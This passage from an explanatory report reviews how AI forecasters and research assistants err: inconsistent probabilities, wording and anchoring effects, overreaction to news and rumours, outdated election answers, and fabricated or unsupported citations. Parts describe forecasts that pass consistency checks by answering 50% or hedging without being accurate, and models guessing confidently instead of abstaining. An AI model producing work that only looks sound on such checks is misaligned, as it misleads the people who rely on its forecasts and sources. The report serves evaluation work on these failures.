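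Yuan and colleagues use an example to show why making forecasts consistent may not make them all more accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the right answers were 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

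When Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with search, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation missed 100% by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared gap). Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but worsened the Brier score by 4.0%. The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence collected for the related questions.

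### Why a forecaster that always answers 50% passes

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. It also passes the paraphrase check, because its answer never depends on the wording. It passes seven of the ten checks in all. It fails the conditional check, because it gives the joint event 50% when its other two answers multiply to 25%. It also fails a three-event version of that check. These two checks tracked accuracy best in the study by Paleka and colleagues.

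Hedging has the same effect to a lesser degree. If a forecaster moves every forecast halfway to 50%, its 60% and 55% become 55% and 52.5%. Their sum then exceeds 100% by 7.5 points instead of 15, although the forecaster has learned nothing. Moving forecasts away from 50% increases the excess. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the √3 correction increased GPT-5.1's errors on negations and on sets of mutually exclusive outcomes by 28%.

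Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be extremely confident without contradicting itself, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A good consistency score is therefore worth little without evidence that the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A bad score is more informative, because it shows that some of the forecasts are wrong.

### Asking related questions together

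*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models were extremely consistent when forecasting several outcomes of the same event. For example, they gave Bitcoin a lower chance of ending 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. This seems to contradict the findings above, but consistency is much easier when a model is given the related questions together.

Andrews and Sarkar found that the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt. Putting just an event and its complement together also reduced the inconsistency, while pairing questions with little logical connection increased it.

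Asking questions together also changed how models judged conjunctions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described invented people and asked how likely each was to have an unexpected trait, and how likely each was to have both that trait and a more fitting one. The second probability should never be higher than the first. Asking the two questions in separate prompts instead of one raised the second probability relative to the first by 2 to 3 points in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The effect is small and does not mean that the models usually broke the rule. Jhang cites another experiment from 2026, in which GPT-5 broke it in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%.

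A tester should ask related questions separately, because different users ask them in separate sessions. Someone who needs several consistent forecasts is better off asking for them in one prompt. Consistent forecasts are easier to use, but the reconciliation experiment with GPT-5.1 shows that they may not be more accurate.

### The same question in other words

For more than half of the paraphrased pairs, o1-mini's two forecasts were at least as inconsistent as forecasts of 50% and 60% would be. Part of that was probably chance. One answer to each wording is not enough to separate the effect of the wording from the variation between runs, which is considerable in some systems. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, the errors on negations and mutually exclusive outcomes fell by 42%, so a good part of the inconsistency was noise. But Andrews and Sarkar got identical answers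 from GPT-OSS-120B on all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging helped little. That model ran without search, which removes one source of variation.

A fair test of whether paraphrasing a question changes the forecast requires running each wording several times. If the first wording gives 58%, 61% and 60% and the second gives 49%, 51% and 50%, the wording affects the forecast. If both wordings give forecasts ranging from 45% to 65%, it may not.

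A model's overall accuracy can hide these shifts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested 38 versions of the instructions that accompany a question and found that most made almost no difference to accuracy, although urging the model to use Bayesian reasoning reduced it. Individual forecasts may still have changed a good deal, because shifts in both directions can leave the average score unchanged. A user who asks only one question doesn't benefit from this averaging.

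Wording can also affect what a model recommends when the prompt already gives the probabilities. For example, an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of death describe the same treatment. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared such gain and loss wordings in high-stakes decisions and found that the wording often shifted the models' recommendations but rarely reversed them, so a test that counted only reversals would have missed most of the effect. The shift was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. Converting the probabilities to a standard form worked better than telling the model to allow for the framing. Rewriting forecasting questions to a fixed template might therefore help, but the experiment concerned advice and did not test this.

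### The lean towards Yes

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reported in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that an early generation of models leaned towards Yes. They put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, between October 2023 and January 2024. The 1,007 forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with a survey question regardless of its content.

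The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because there were only 31 outcomes. If 57% had been the right average, about 18 of the events should have happened. The actual count of 14 is about 1.4 standard deviations lower, which could easily be chance.

Asking each question together with its negation gives a cleaner test, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes. A forecaster that leans towards Yes will give both versions too high a probability, so the totals will tend to exceed 100%. If the 60% and 55% were typical, the forecaster would be adding about 7.5 points to every Yes. Totals below 100% would indicate a lean towards No, and totals scattered evenly around 100% would indicate inconsistency without a lean. The arbitrage measure and the squared gap can't reveal a lean, because they are the same for totals of 115% and 85%. A tester should also record the average total.

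Outside forecasting, newer results do not support a general lean towards Yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) analysed answers to nearly 38,000 question variations and found that models leaned towards No in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that, when judging whether an inference was valid, some models leaned strongly towards Yes and others strongly towards No. A new model could lean either way. However, these experiments asked for a Yes or a No, and a model that favours one word may not shift its probabilities in the same direction.

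### Numbers that should not matter

Researchers usually test for anchoring by mentioning a number and checking whether the answer moves towards it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models this way on 100 questions about quantities. In one kind of question, the model had to compare the quantity with a number before estimating it, for example by saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. In the other, the prompt mentioned an unrelated number first, for example that a slot machine had stopped on 114, before asking for the weight of a pelican. Each question was run 100 times with each prompt.

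To measure anchoring in the first kind of question, Huang and colleagues took the difference between the median answer after a high number and the median answer after a low one, then divided it by the difference between the two numbers. This index is 0 if the numbers had no effect and 1 if the answers moved as far as the numbers did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Across both kinds of question, the share with clear anchoring ranged from 61% for the smallest model to 22% for Qwen3-235B, one of two reasoning models in the test. That model showed clear anchoring on only 5% of questions of the slot-machine type. In simulated price negotiations, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*).

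The fjord question has a weakness, because a sensible person might suspect that someone who asks about 2,500 fjords has a reason for choosing that number. Jhang addressed this by presenting the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Each number was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. A forecaster that weighs evidence properly should ignore the random number but may give the sourced one some weight.

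With the random number, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95, so its answers moved almost as much as the number did. The index was 0.04 for GPT-OSS-120B, and the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also moved little. Jhang then had the models give five weighted estimates instead of one. This cut Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's to 0.20, just as corrections for overconfidence can help one model and harm another.

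These results may make current models look safer for forecasting than they are. The questions had factual answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many of them that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of its anchoring. A model is less likely to rely on an anchor when it can already answer the question. Forecasting questions have no known answer, so the model's confidence matters. According to research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models with low confidence can be anchored even when they are accurate, while confidently wrong models can resist anchoring.

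Only Andrews and Sarkar tested irrelevant numbers on actual forecasts. They added a short note from the user to the stock questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". This made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts more inconsistent. Anchoring would have that effect, because pulling the forecasts for an event and its complement towards 70% raises their total above 100%. But a note about having had coffee that morning, which contains no number, also increased the inconsistency, so some of the effect seems to come from any irrelevant remark. Andrews and Sarkar did not measure whether the forecasts moved towards 70%, which would have shown how much of the effect was anchoring. The two notes with the largest effect were one in which a self-confessed novice gave a gut feeling of 70% and one in which the user mentioned feeling optimistic. With notes of this kind, inconsistency could rise tenfold.

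### Numbers that deserve some weight

It is reasonable for a model to move its forecast towards a number in the prompt when that number depends on the event. A phone battery's being at 70% is unrelated to whether a stock will rise, so it is no reason to change the forecast. A market price carries information that the model may lack, because the price would probably have been different if traders had known of reasons to expect another outcome. Numbers from users' opinions and news articles are less clear cases. A model may move towards a user's number merely because it tends to agree with users, and towards a number in a news article because it overrates recent news.

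Schoenegger and colleagues tested how GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing an informative number, the median forecast of a human crowd. The prompt included warnings against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too much. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models made larger revisions when their first forecasts were further from the median. However, averaging each model's first forecast with the human median gave scores of 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, significantly better than the models' own revisions.

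A number deserves more weight the more accurate it is and the more it adds to what the forecaster already knows. Alur and colleagues estimated how much weight a market price deserves by finding the mix of price and AI forecast that best fitted the outcomes. On ForecastBench, where their system was more accurate than the market, the price added nothing. On MarketLiquid, a benchmark with more accurate prices, the best mix gave about two-thirds of the weight to the price and the rest to the AI forecast, and it was more accurate than either alone. With those weights, a forecast of 30% and a price of 60% combine to 50%.

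Murphy calls the crowd estimate the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions, where submitting it unchanged scores about 81.5 out of 100. A model can still add information if it evaluates that estimate before accepting it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether certain words would come up in companies' earnings calls. Forecasts were better calibrated when the prompt treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and combining these forecasts with the market probability improved them further.

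Adding expert opinion to a prompt can also make a model's forecasts less accurate even when it makes them look better. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast companies' earnings per share with and without the consensus of professional analysts in the prompt. With the consensus, 60% of forecasts fell within the analysts' range, up from 41%, but the forecasts were further from the earnings the companies later reported.

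## Too much weight on the latest news, and reliance on outdated facts

A news report usually contains some evidence, so an AI forecaster has to judge how much. Recency bias is giving the latest news more weight than that evidence warrants. The opposite error is answering from old knowledge after the facts have changed. Correcting one error can worsen the other, since a model told to discount the news is more likely to miss a changed deadline.

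### How far a report should move a forecast

Suppose a minister has a 5% chance of resigning in any given month. Newspaper reports of a coming resignation appear in 60% of the months that end in one and in 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 months, 50 end in a resignation, and 30 of those have a report. Of the other 950, 190 have a report. The minister therefore resigns in 30 of the 220 months with a report, or about 14%.

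Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{19}\times 3 = \frac{3}{19}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not coming. A forecaster who answers 40% has raised the odds of a resignation to 2/3, which is 12.7 times the old odds. This treats the likelihood ratio as 12.7, when the correct figure is 3.

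A forecaster could reach 40% by overreacting to the report or by starting from the wrong base rate. One who starts from 18% and gives the report its proper weight also ends up at about 40%. A tester therefore needs to know the forecast before the news as well as after it.

People overreact too. An exponent on the likelihood ratio can express the degree of overreaction. The exponent is 1 for a proper update and about 2.3 in the example. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports a comparable measure for people. In one group of participants, it averaged 2.1 in an abstract task with an urn and 3.3 when the evidence came with a story.

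### Forecasts with and without news

Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025, and none could search. The table shows the average share of questions the four models got right.

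| Category | Right without news | Right with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall, news made little difference. GPT-5 went from 94 right answers to 99, while the other three models each got three to six fewer right. The differences between categories are larger but uncertain, because each category had only 25 questions. In entertainment, each model got three or four fewer right with news, and all four were given the same snippets, so one misleading article could have lowered all four scores.

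The paper's Brier scores are less reliable than its counts of right answers. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its Brier score would have been no higher than 0.34. Some models evidently stated their confidence in whichever answer they had chosen, as in KalshiBench.

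Karkar and Chopra used the models' reasoning to identify three ways in which news turned right answers into wrong ones. Their example of one, recency bias, is a question about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. Without news, a model gave what appears to be a 34% chance, because the index was struggling to pass 6,000. After reading headlines about record highs and raised targets, it gave 54%, and the index fell short. That change would be right if the headlines were 2.3 times as likely to appear when the index was going to pass 6,050 as when it wasn't. Karkar and Chopra don't estimate this ratio, so it is hard to say whether 2.3 was too high. The forecast got worse, but that doesn't settle the question, because a sound update can also turn out badly.

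Their example of giving too much weight to rumours is more convincing. A model was 85% confident that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it became 65% confident that tariffs would exceed that level. If its probability of a rise above 150% went from 15% to 65%, the model treated the headlines as more than ten times as likely to appear if the rise was coming than if it was not. But similar headlines also appear about many measures that governments never adopt.

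In the example of definition drift, the question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model took MATS to mean the trucking show and changed its correct answer of Yes to No. It may have weighed the snippets sensibly as evidence about the trucking show, so telling it to discount recent news would not have fixed the error.

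### Rumours and repeated reports

A forecaster should usually give a rumour less weight than a confirmed fact. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used short everyday scenes to test whether models do this. Each model estimated the probability that a statement about the scene was true, then estimated it again given one more sentence of evidence. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

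OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol moved its probability in the expected direction by an average of 25.3 points for a fact and 19.9 points for hearsay. But it discounted hearsay much less when the sentence supported the statement. Supporting facts raised the probability by 25.9 points and supporting hearsay raised it by 23.3, while opposing facts lowered it by 24.7 and opposing hearsay by 16.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern, and GPT-OSS-120B hardly discounted hearsay. If models treat news the same way, a rumour that something will happen raises their forecasts almost as much as a confirmed report would. Jhang makes no claim about how large the discount should be, and an unnamed person describing an everyday scene may well be reliable.

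Repetition can also inflate a forecast. If five newspapers repeat one agency's report about the minister, the chance of a resignation is still about 14%. A forecaster who treats them as five independent reports triples the odds five times and arrives at 93%.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how retrieved news affected small open models on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Only 15% of the events happened. Without news, Qwen2.5-7B forecast 33% on average and had a Brier score of 0.159. With up to ten articles per question, its average forecast rose to 49% and its score worsened to 0.250. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127.

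The higher average forecast accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.09 increase in the Brier score, one part of which is the squared gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The model became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so the articles were informative, but it took too many of them as reasons to expect a Yes. News coverage may encourage this, because newspapers write about a possible merger far more often than about the absence of one.

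A prompt that stressed base rates and discounted speculation improved the score to 0.184, but Lu and Zhang also filtered the articles more strictly in that version, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement. They got 0.222 when they had the model make one forecast from each article and one without any, then took the median. Because the model saw only one article at a time, it couldn't count several articles as separate confirmations.

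### When forecasts should follow the news more closely

Other experiments found that models react too little. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles and compared how models and the human crowd changed their forecasts. Across 1,613 pairs, the models often moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

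These were small open models, and the study's design probably exaggerates the shortfall. The crowd had followed each question since it opened, while the model saw one news snippet. One of the two confidence measures was also a 1-to-10 scale, too coarse to record a change from 60% to 65%.

In Prophet Arena, the live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a search agent collects news sources and current market prices for each event and gives every model the same collection. Differences between the models' forecasts therefore come from how they use the evidence, not how well they search. On 1,367 events that resolved by October 2025, the sources and prices improved the forecasts. But the models misunderstood some sources, and they stayed more cautious than the markets and were slower to absorb new information as the outcome approached. Halawi and colleagues' system had also fallen behind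 the crowd at that stage.

A model that gave all relevant articles similar weight could overreact to rumours and underreact to decisive news. Suppose it treats every article as ten times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't. A single article then raises its forecast from a base rate of 5% to 34%. That is far too high for the rumour about the minister, which justified 14%, and far too low for an official announcement, which might be a thousand times as likely if the resignation is real and would justify 98%. This explanation would account for both sets of results, but none of these studies tests it.

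News therefore helps most when it nearly settles the question and the forecaster recognises this. It also helps when the forecaster can search again for missing information, as the AIA Forecaster does.

### A preference for newer pages

A search step that puts newer pages first can bias a forecast towards recent news before the model evaluates any evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven older models sort 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models sort the list again.

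The average year of the top ten passages rose by 1.3 to 1.4 years with GPT-4o and by up to 4.8 years with Llama 3 8B. A rise of 1.3 years is modest, equivalent to replacing the passage in seventh place with the one in 20th.

This experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the dates. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling with the rest of the list would have made the top ten newer on average, even if the model had ignored the dates. In a second test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of equally relevant passages, put a 1980 date on the one a model had preferred and a 2025 date on the other, and found that models reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average. Some of these reversals, too, may have been due to chance. A tester could check by also running the pairs with the newer date on the preferred passage, which should produce far fewer reversals if the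 dates matter.

Preferring newer pages is sometimes right. Someone who asks when voter registration closes needs the latest page, but a base rate for ministerial resignations should come from many years of records.

### Answers from outdated facts

Voting rules are a good test of whether a model's facts are current. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, polling places and postal voting procedures differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election cycle.

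Before the November midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, which it summarises in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). NPR also covered the test (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Researchers took common voter questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The summary reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

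Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. It also summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". The objection seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, so it doesn't answer the finding about voting rules.

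The 13.9% combines outdated answers with other mistakes. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, counted them separately in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Of the responses to its general questions in English, 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Outdated answers can be hard to tell from inaccurate ones. In two responses, Meta's Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4, 2026, a day late. Election Day fell on November 4 in 2025, so the model may have combined the old date with the new year.

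A tester can identify outdated answers more confidently by choosing facts that changed recently and recording both the old and new values. An answer that matches the old value is probably outdated, and any other wrong answer has a different cause. The tester can then check whether the pages the chatbot cited contain the old value. If they do, the chatbot relied on an old page, and if not, it may have relied on its training data.

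The chatbots in the nonprofit's test cited about ten sources per answer, so access to the web had not solved the problem. PBS had already reported in 2024 that chatbots gave voters outdated information. Search may not fully solve the problem in forecasting either, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* cites two 2025 studies in which models' forecasts became less accurate over time even when the models could retrieve recent articles. An outdated fact can damage a forecast as badly as an overreaction to news, because it gives the model the wrong starting point.

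### Telling a good update from an overreaction

To measure how much an article changes a model's forecast, a tester asks the same question several times with the article and several times without it, because forecasts can vary between runs even when the prompt is the same. When Lu and Zhang reran Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the random seed, its forecasts differed by an average of six percentage points, and 12% of them moved from one side of 50% to the other.

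Changes in a forecast are better measured in odds than in percentage points. From 90%, a supporting report with a likelihood ratio of 3 justifies a rise of 6 points to 96%, while an equally strong opposing report justifies a fall of 15 points to 75%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) treats it as a weakness that models in preliminary tests changed their forecasts more after reading articles that opposed them, although a sound forecaster does the same.

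The tester also needs a standard for how large the change should have been. One option is to ask the model how often such reports appear when the event is coming and when it is not. If it answers 60% and 20%, a forecast of 5% should rise to about 14% after it reads the report, so a rise to 40% contradicts its own answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used this design for judgments about people and found models fairly accurate in one scenario. In another, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning the model said the evidence could never appear if the statement were false. An infinite ratio implies that the model should become certain, so the test could not have detected overreaction in those cases.

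Testers can check for overreaction by comparing the change in a model's forecast with the change in a market price. If an article moves the price from 5% to 14% and the model's forecast from 5% to 40%, the model has probably overreacted, although other news may have moved the price in the same period. Testers must also rule out leakage of later information, since recorded publication dates are often wrong, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns.

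The most direct way to judge a model's updates is to compare its new forecasts with what happens. For example, a tester can collect the questions on which news raised the forecast from about 5% to about 40%. If about 40% of those events happen, the updates were about the right size, and if only 14% happen, they were too large. Around fifty such forecasts would be enough to tell these two cases apart, but the tester has to wait for the outcomes.

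A quicker test is to reverse the order of the articles. If the order carries no information, it shouldn't affect the forecast, so a model that follows whichever article comes last is giving that article too much weight. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the order of the evidence had some effect on models, and that they still deviated from Bayes' rule when told to follow it.

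Murphy tried having a program update the forecast instead of the model. The model estimates how well each new piece of evidence fits each possible outcome, without seeing the current forecast, and the program then applies Bayes' rule. The program can also raise each likelihood ratio to a power below 1, which counteracts overreaction by reducing the evidence's effect on the forecast. Murphy chose that power using the same 80 questions used to evaluate the method, so the benefit of this adjustment on new questions is uncertain.

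## Fabricated citations and sources that do not support the claim

Suppose the research assistant tells the investor from the earlier example that large technology companies take "about ten weeks" to get from an S-1 filing to their first day of trading, and cites a journal article. The article may not exist, or it may exist under a different year or web address. The reference may also be correct, but the article contains nothing about ten weeks.

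The answer could still be right in all three cases. What the investor loses is the means of confirming it.

### How to check for each error

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. Checkers look for one by searching for the title, but a failed search is weak evidence that the work does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers. The first search failed to find 4.9% of the titles. Excluding entries that were not academic works and correcting titles that the software had misread reduced that share to 1.54%.

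A program can check for wrong details in a reference to a real work by looking up the identifier and comparing the record with the reference. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier, and PubMed, the main database of medical literature, gives each article a number. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that when GPT-4o wrote reviews on mental health, 36% of its references to real journal articles had a wrong DOI. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked seven details in each of 2,736 references and found that fewer than half of the references were entirely correct and about 7% were fabricated.

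An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not support the claim, and a reader can detect it only by reading the work. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that stated a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective and cited the PubMed number of an eye study that does not mention vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, so only the PubMed number was wrong.

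That example could count as a wrong detail or an unsupported claim, depending on whether the checker follows the identifier or looks up the trial. A program can replace a wrong identifier, but if the right article doesn't support the claim either, someone has to change the claim. An audit that follows only the identifier can't tell these cases apart.

A source may also support a claim only partly, and a summary can overstate a study that it cites correctly. Even a source that fully supports the claim may be too old or too weak for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* raises this separate issue for health advice.

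### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Walters and Wilder (2023) provided the early baseline in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had two versions of ChatGPT, neither with access to search, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched databases and websites for every reference. Many of the invented references combined real authors with fictitious titles, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out, so a familiar author's name did not show that a reference was real.

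By 2025 many assistants could search the web, and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools named the right source. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the researchers gave the tools passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. eWeek reports error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

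The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions instead. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at the broadcasters graded the answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the answers came from the free versions of four assistants in 14 languages. EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises a medical audit called SourceCheckup, which found that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the models retrieved documents.

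Several audits published in 2026 examined longer reports and research agents:

- Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether links worked, and looked up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The models date from 2024 and 2025.
- Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote cardiology reviews with web search switched on.
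- Jeong audited three open models that could query ten biomedical databases, checking first whether each cited record existed and then whether it supported the claim.
- Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared claims with the web pages that 14 models cited for them.
- Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, did the same for three leading open-source research agents and traced each error to the step that introduced it.

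| Study | Sample | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | 636 references | The researchers | 55% fabricated (GPT-3.5), 18% (GPT-4) |
| CJR | 1,600 answers | The researchers | Over 60% wrong |
| EBU | 2,709 answers | Journalists | 31% with serious sourcing problems |
| Rao and colleagues | Links from ten models and agents | A program | 3–13% probably never existed |
| Yesil Science | 8,050 references | Comparison with PubMed | 11.5% (GPT-5.5) to 29.6% (Gemini) faulty |
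| Jeong | 4,863 citations | A program, then two language models | 0.7% nonexistent; 15.9% or 10.6% of the rest unsupportive |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims and their cited pages | A language model | 39–77% supported (commercial models) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences from 20 reports per agent | A language model | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% supported |

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The table's 55% for 2023 and 15.9% for 2026 measure different problems, so they can't be compared directly. Walters and Wilder counted works that don't exist, while Jeong's 15.9% counts existing works that don't support the claim. The share of cited works that don't exist fell much more than this comparison suggests, from 55% or 18% to 0.7%, although the subjects and models differ too.

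The reported error rate also depends on whether a study counts faulty answers or faulty citations. If each answer contains ten citations, and each citation has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of answers will contain at least one wrong citation. The EBU and the BBC counted faulty answers, which gives a higher rate than counting faulty citations would for the same assistant.

Graders also differ in strictness. Jeong's main judge rated 37.4% of the existing sources as supporting their claims, 46.7% as partly supporting them and 15.9% as not supporting them. Counting partial support as failure would raise the failure rate from 15.9% to 62.6%. Onweller and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", and counted anything contradicted, absent or uncertain as a "no". Their low scores and Jeong's 15.9% failure rate might therefore come from citations of similar quality.

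The paper's method may also reject some good citations. It checks each claim against each cited page separately, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, both citations can be rejected because neither page supports the whole sentence. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that are the model's own commentary. The paper reports a sample of 130 queries, but the share of queries that produced a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth for all 14 models, which suggests about 30 queries per model.

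None of these audits includes the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is First Proof's test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model's citations were weaker than its mathematics.

### Invented references in published work

Two audits of the scientific literature show how much the count of invented references can depend on the method. Zhao and colleagues estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 in papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*.

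Zhao and colleagues estimate the number of fabricated references from the rise in untraceable ones, without identifying individual fakes. Some references were untraceable before language models existed, because of misprints and gaps in databases, so the researchers use the earlier rate as a baseline and count only the increase. Their estimate would be too high if something other than AI had also made references harder to trace. But the increase was larger in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

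The *Lancet* audit checked individual references, but it excluded the 23% that had no PubMed number, according to the method reprinted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so many fabrications were probably excluded. The *Lancet* figure is therefore better read as a minimum, and the larger figure as an estimate for a wider range of fields.

Editors and moderators miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The invented references are also spread across many papers, with only a few in each, so rejecting a few very bad manuscripts would not remove them.

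Computer science conferences have the same problem. *GhostCite* (2026) checked about 2.2 million citations in papers from eight leading venues and flagged 2,530 as possibly invalid. The Decoder reports that the preprint server arXiv now threatens to ban authors for one year if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources.

Consulting firms have been caught making these errors too. Hale (2026) describes one case in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, and Hetzscholdt lists a refund by Deloitte among the costs of such errors in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*.

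### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models that can't recall a reference often state something false instead of leaving it out. The explanation has one part for each main stage of training.

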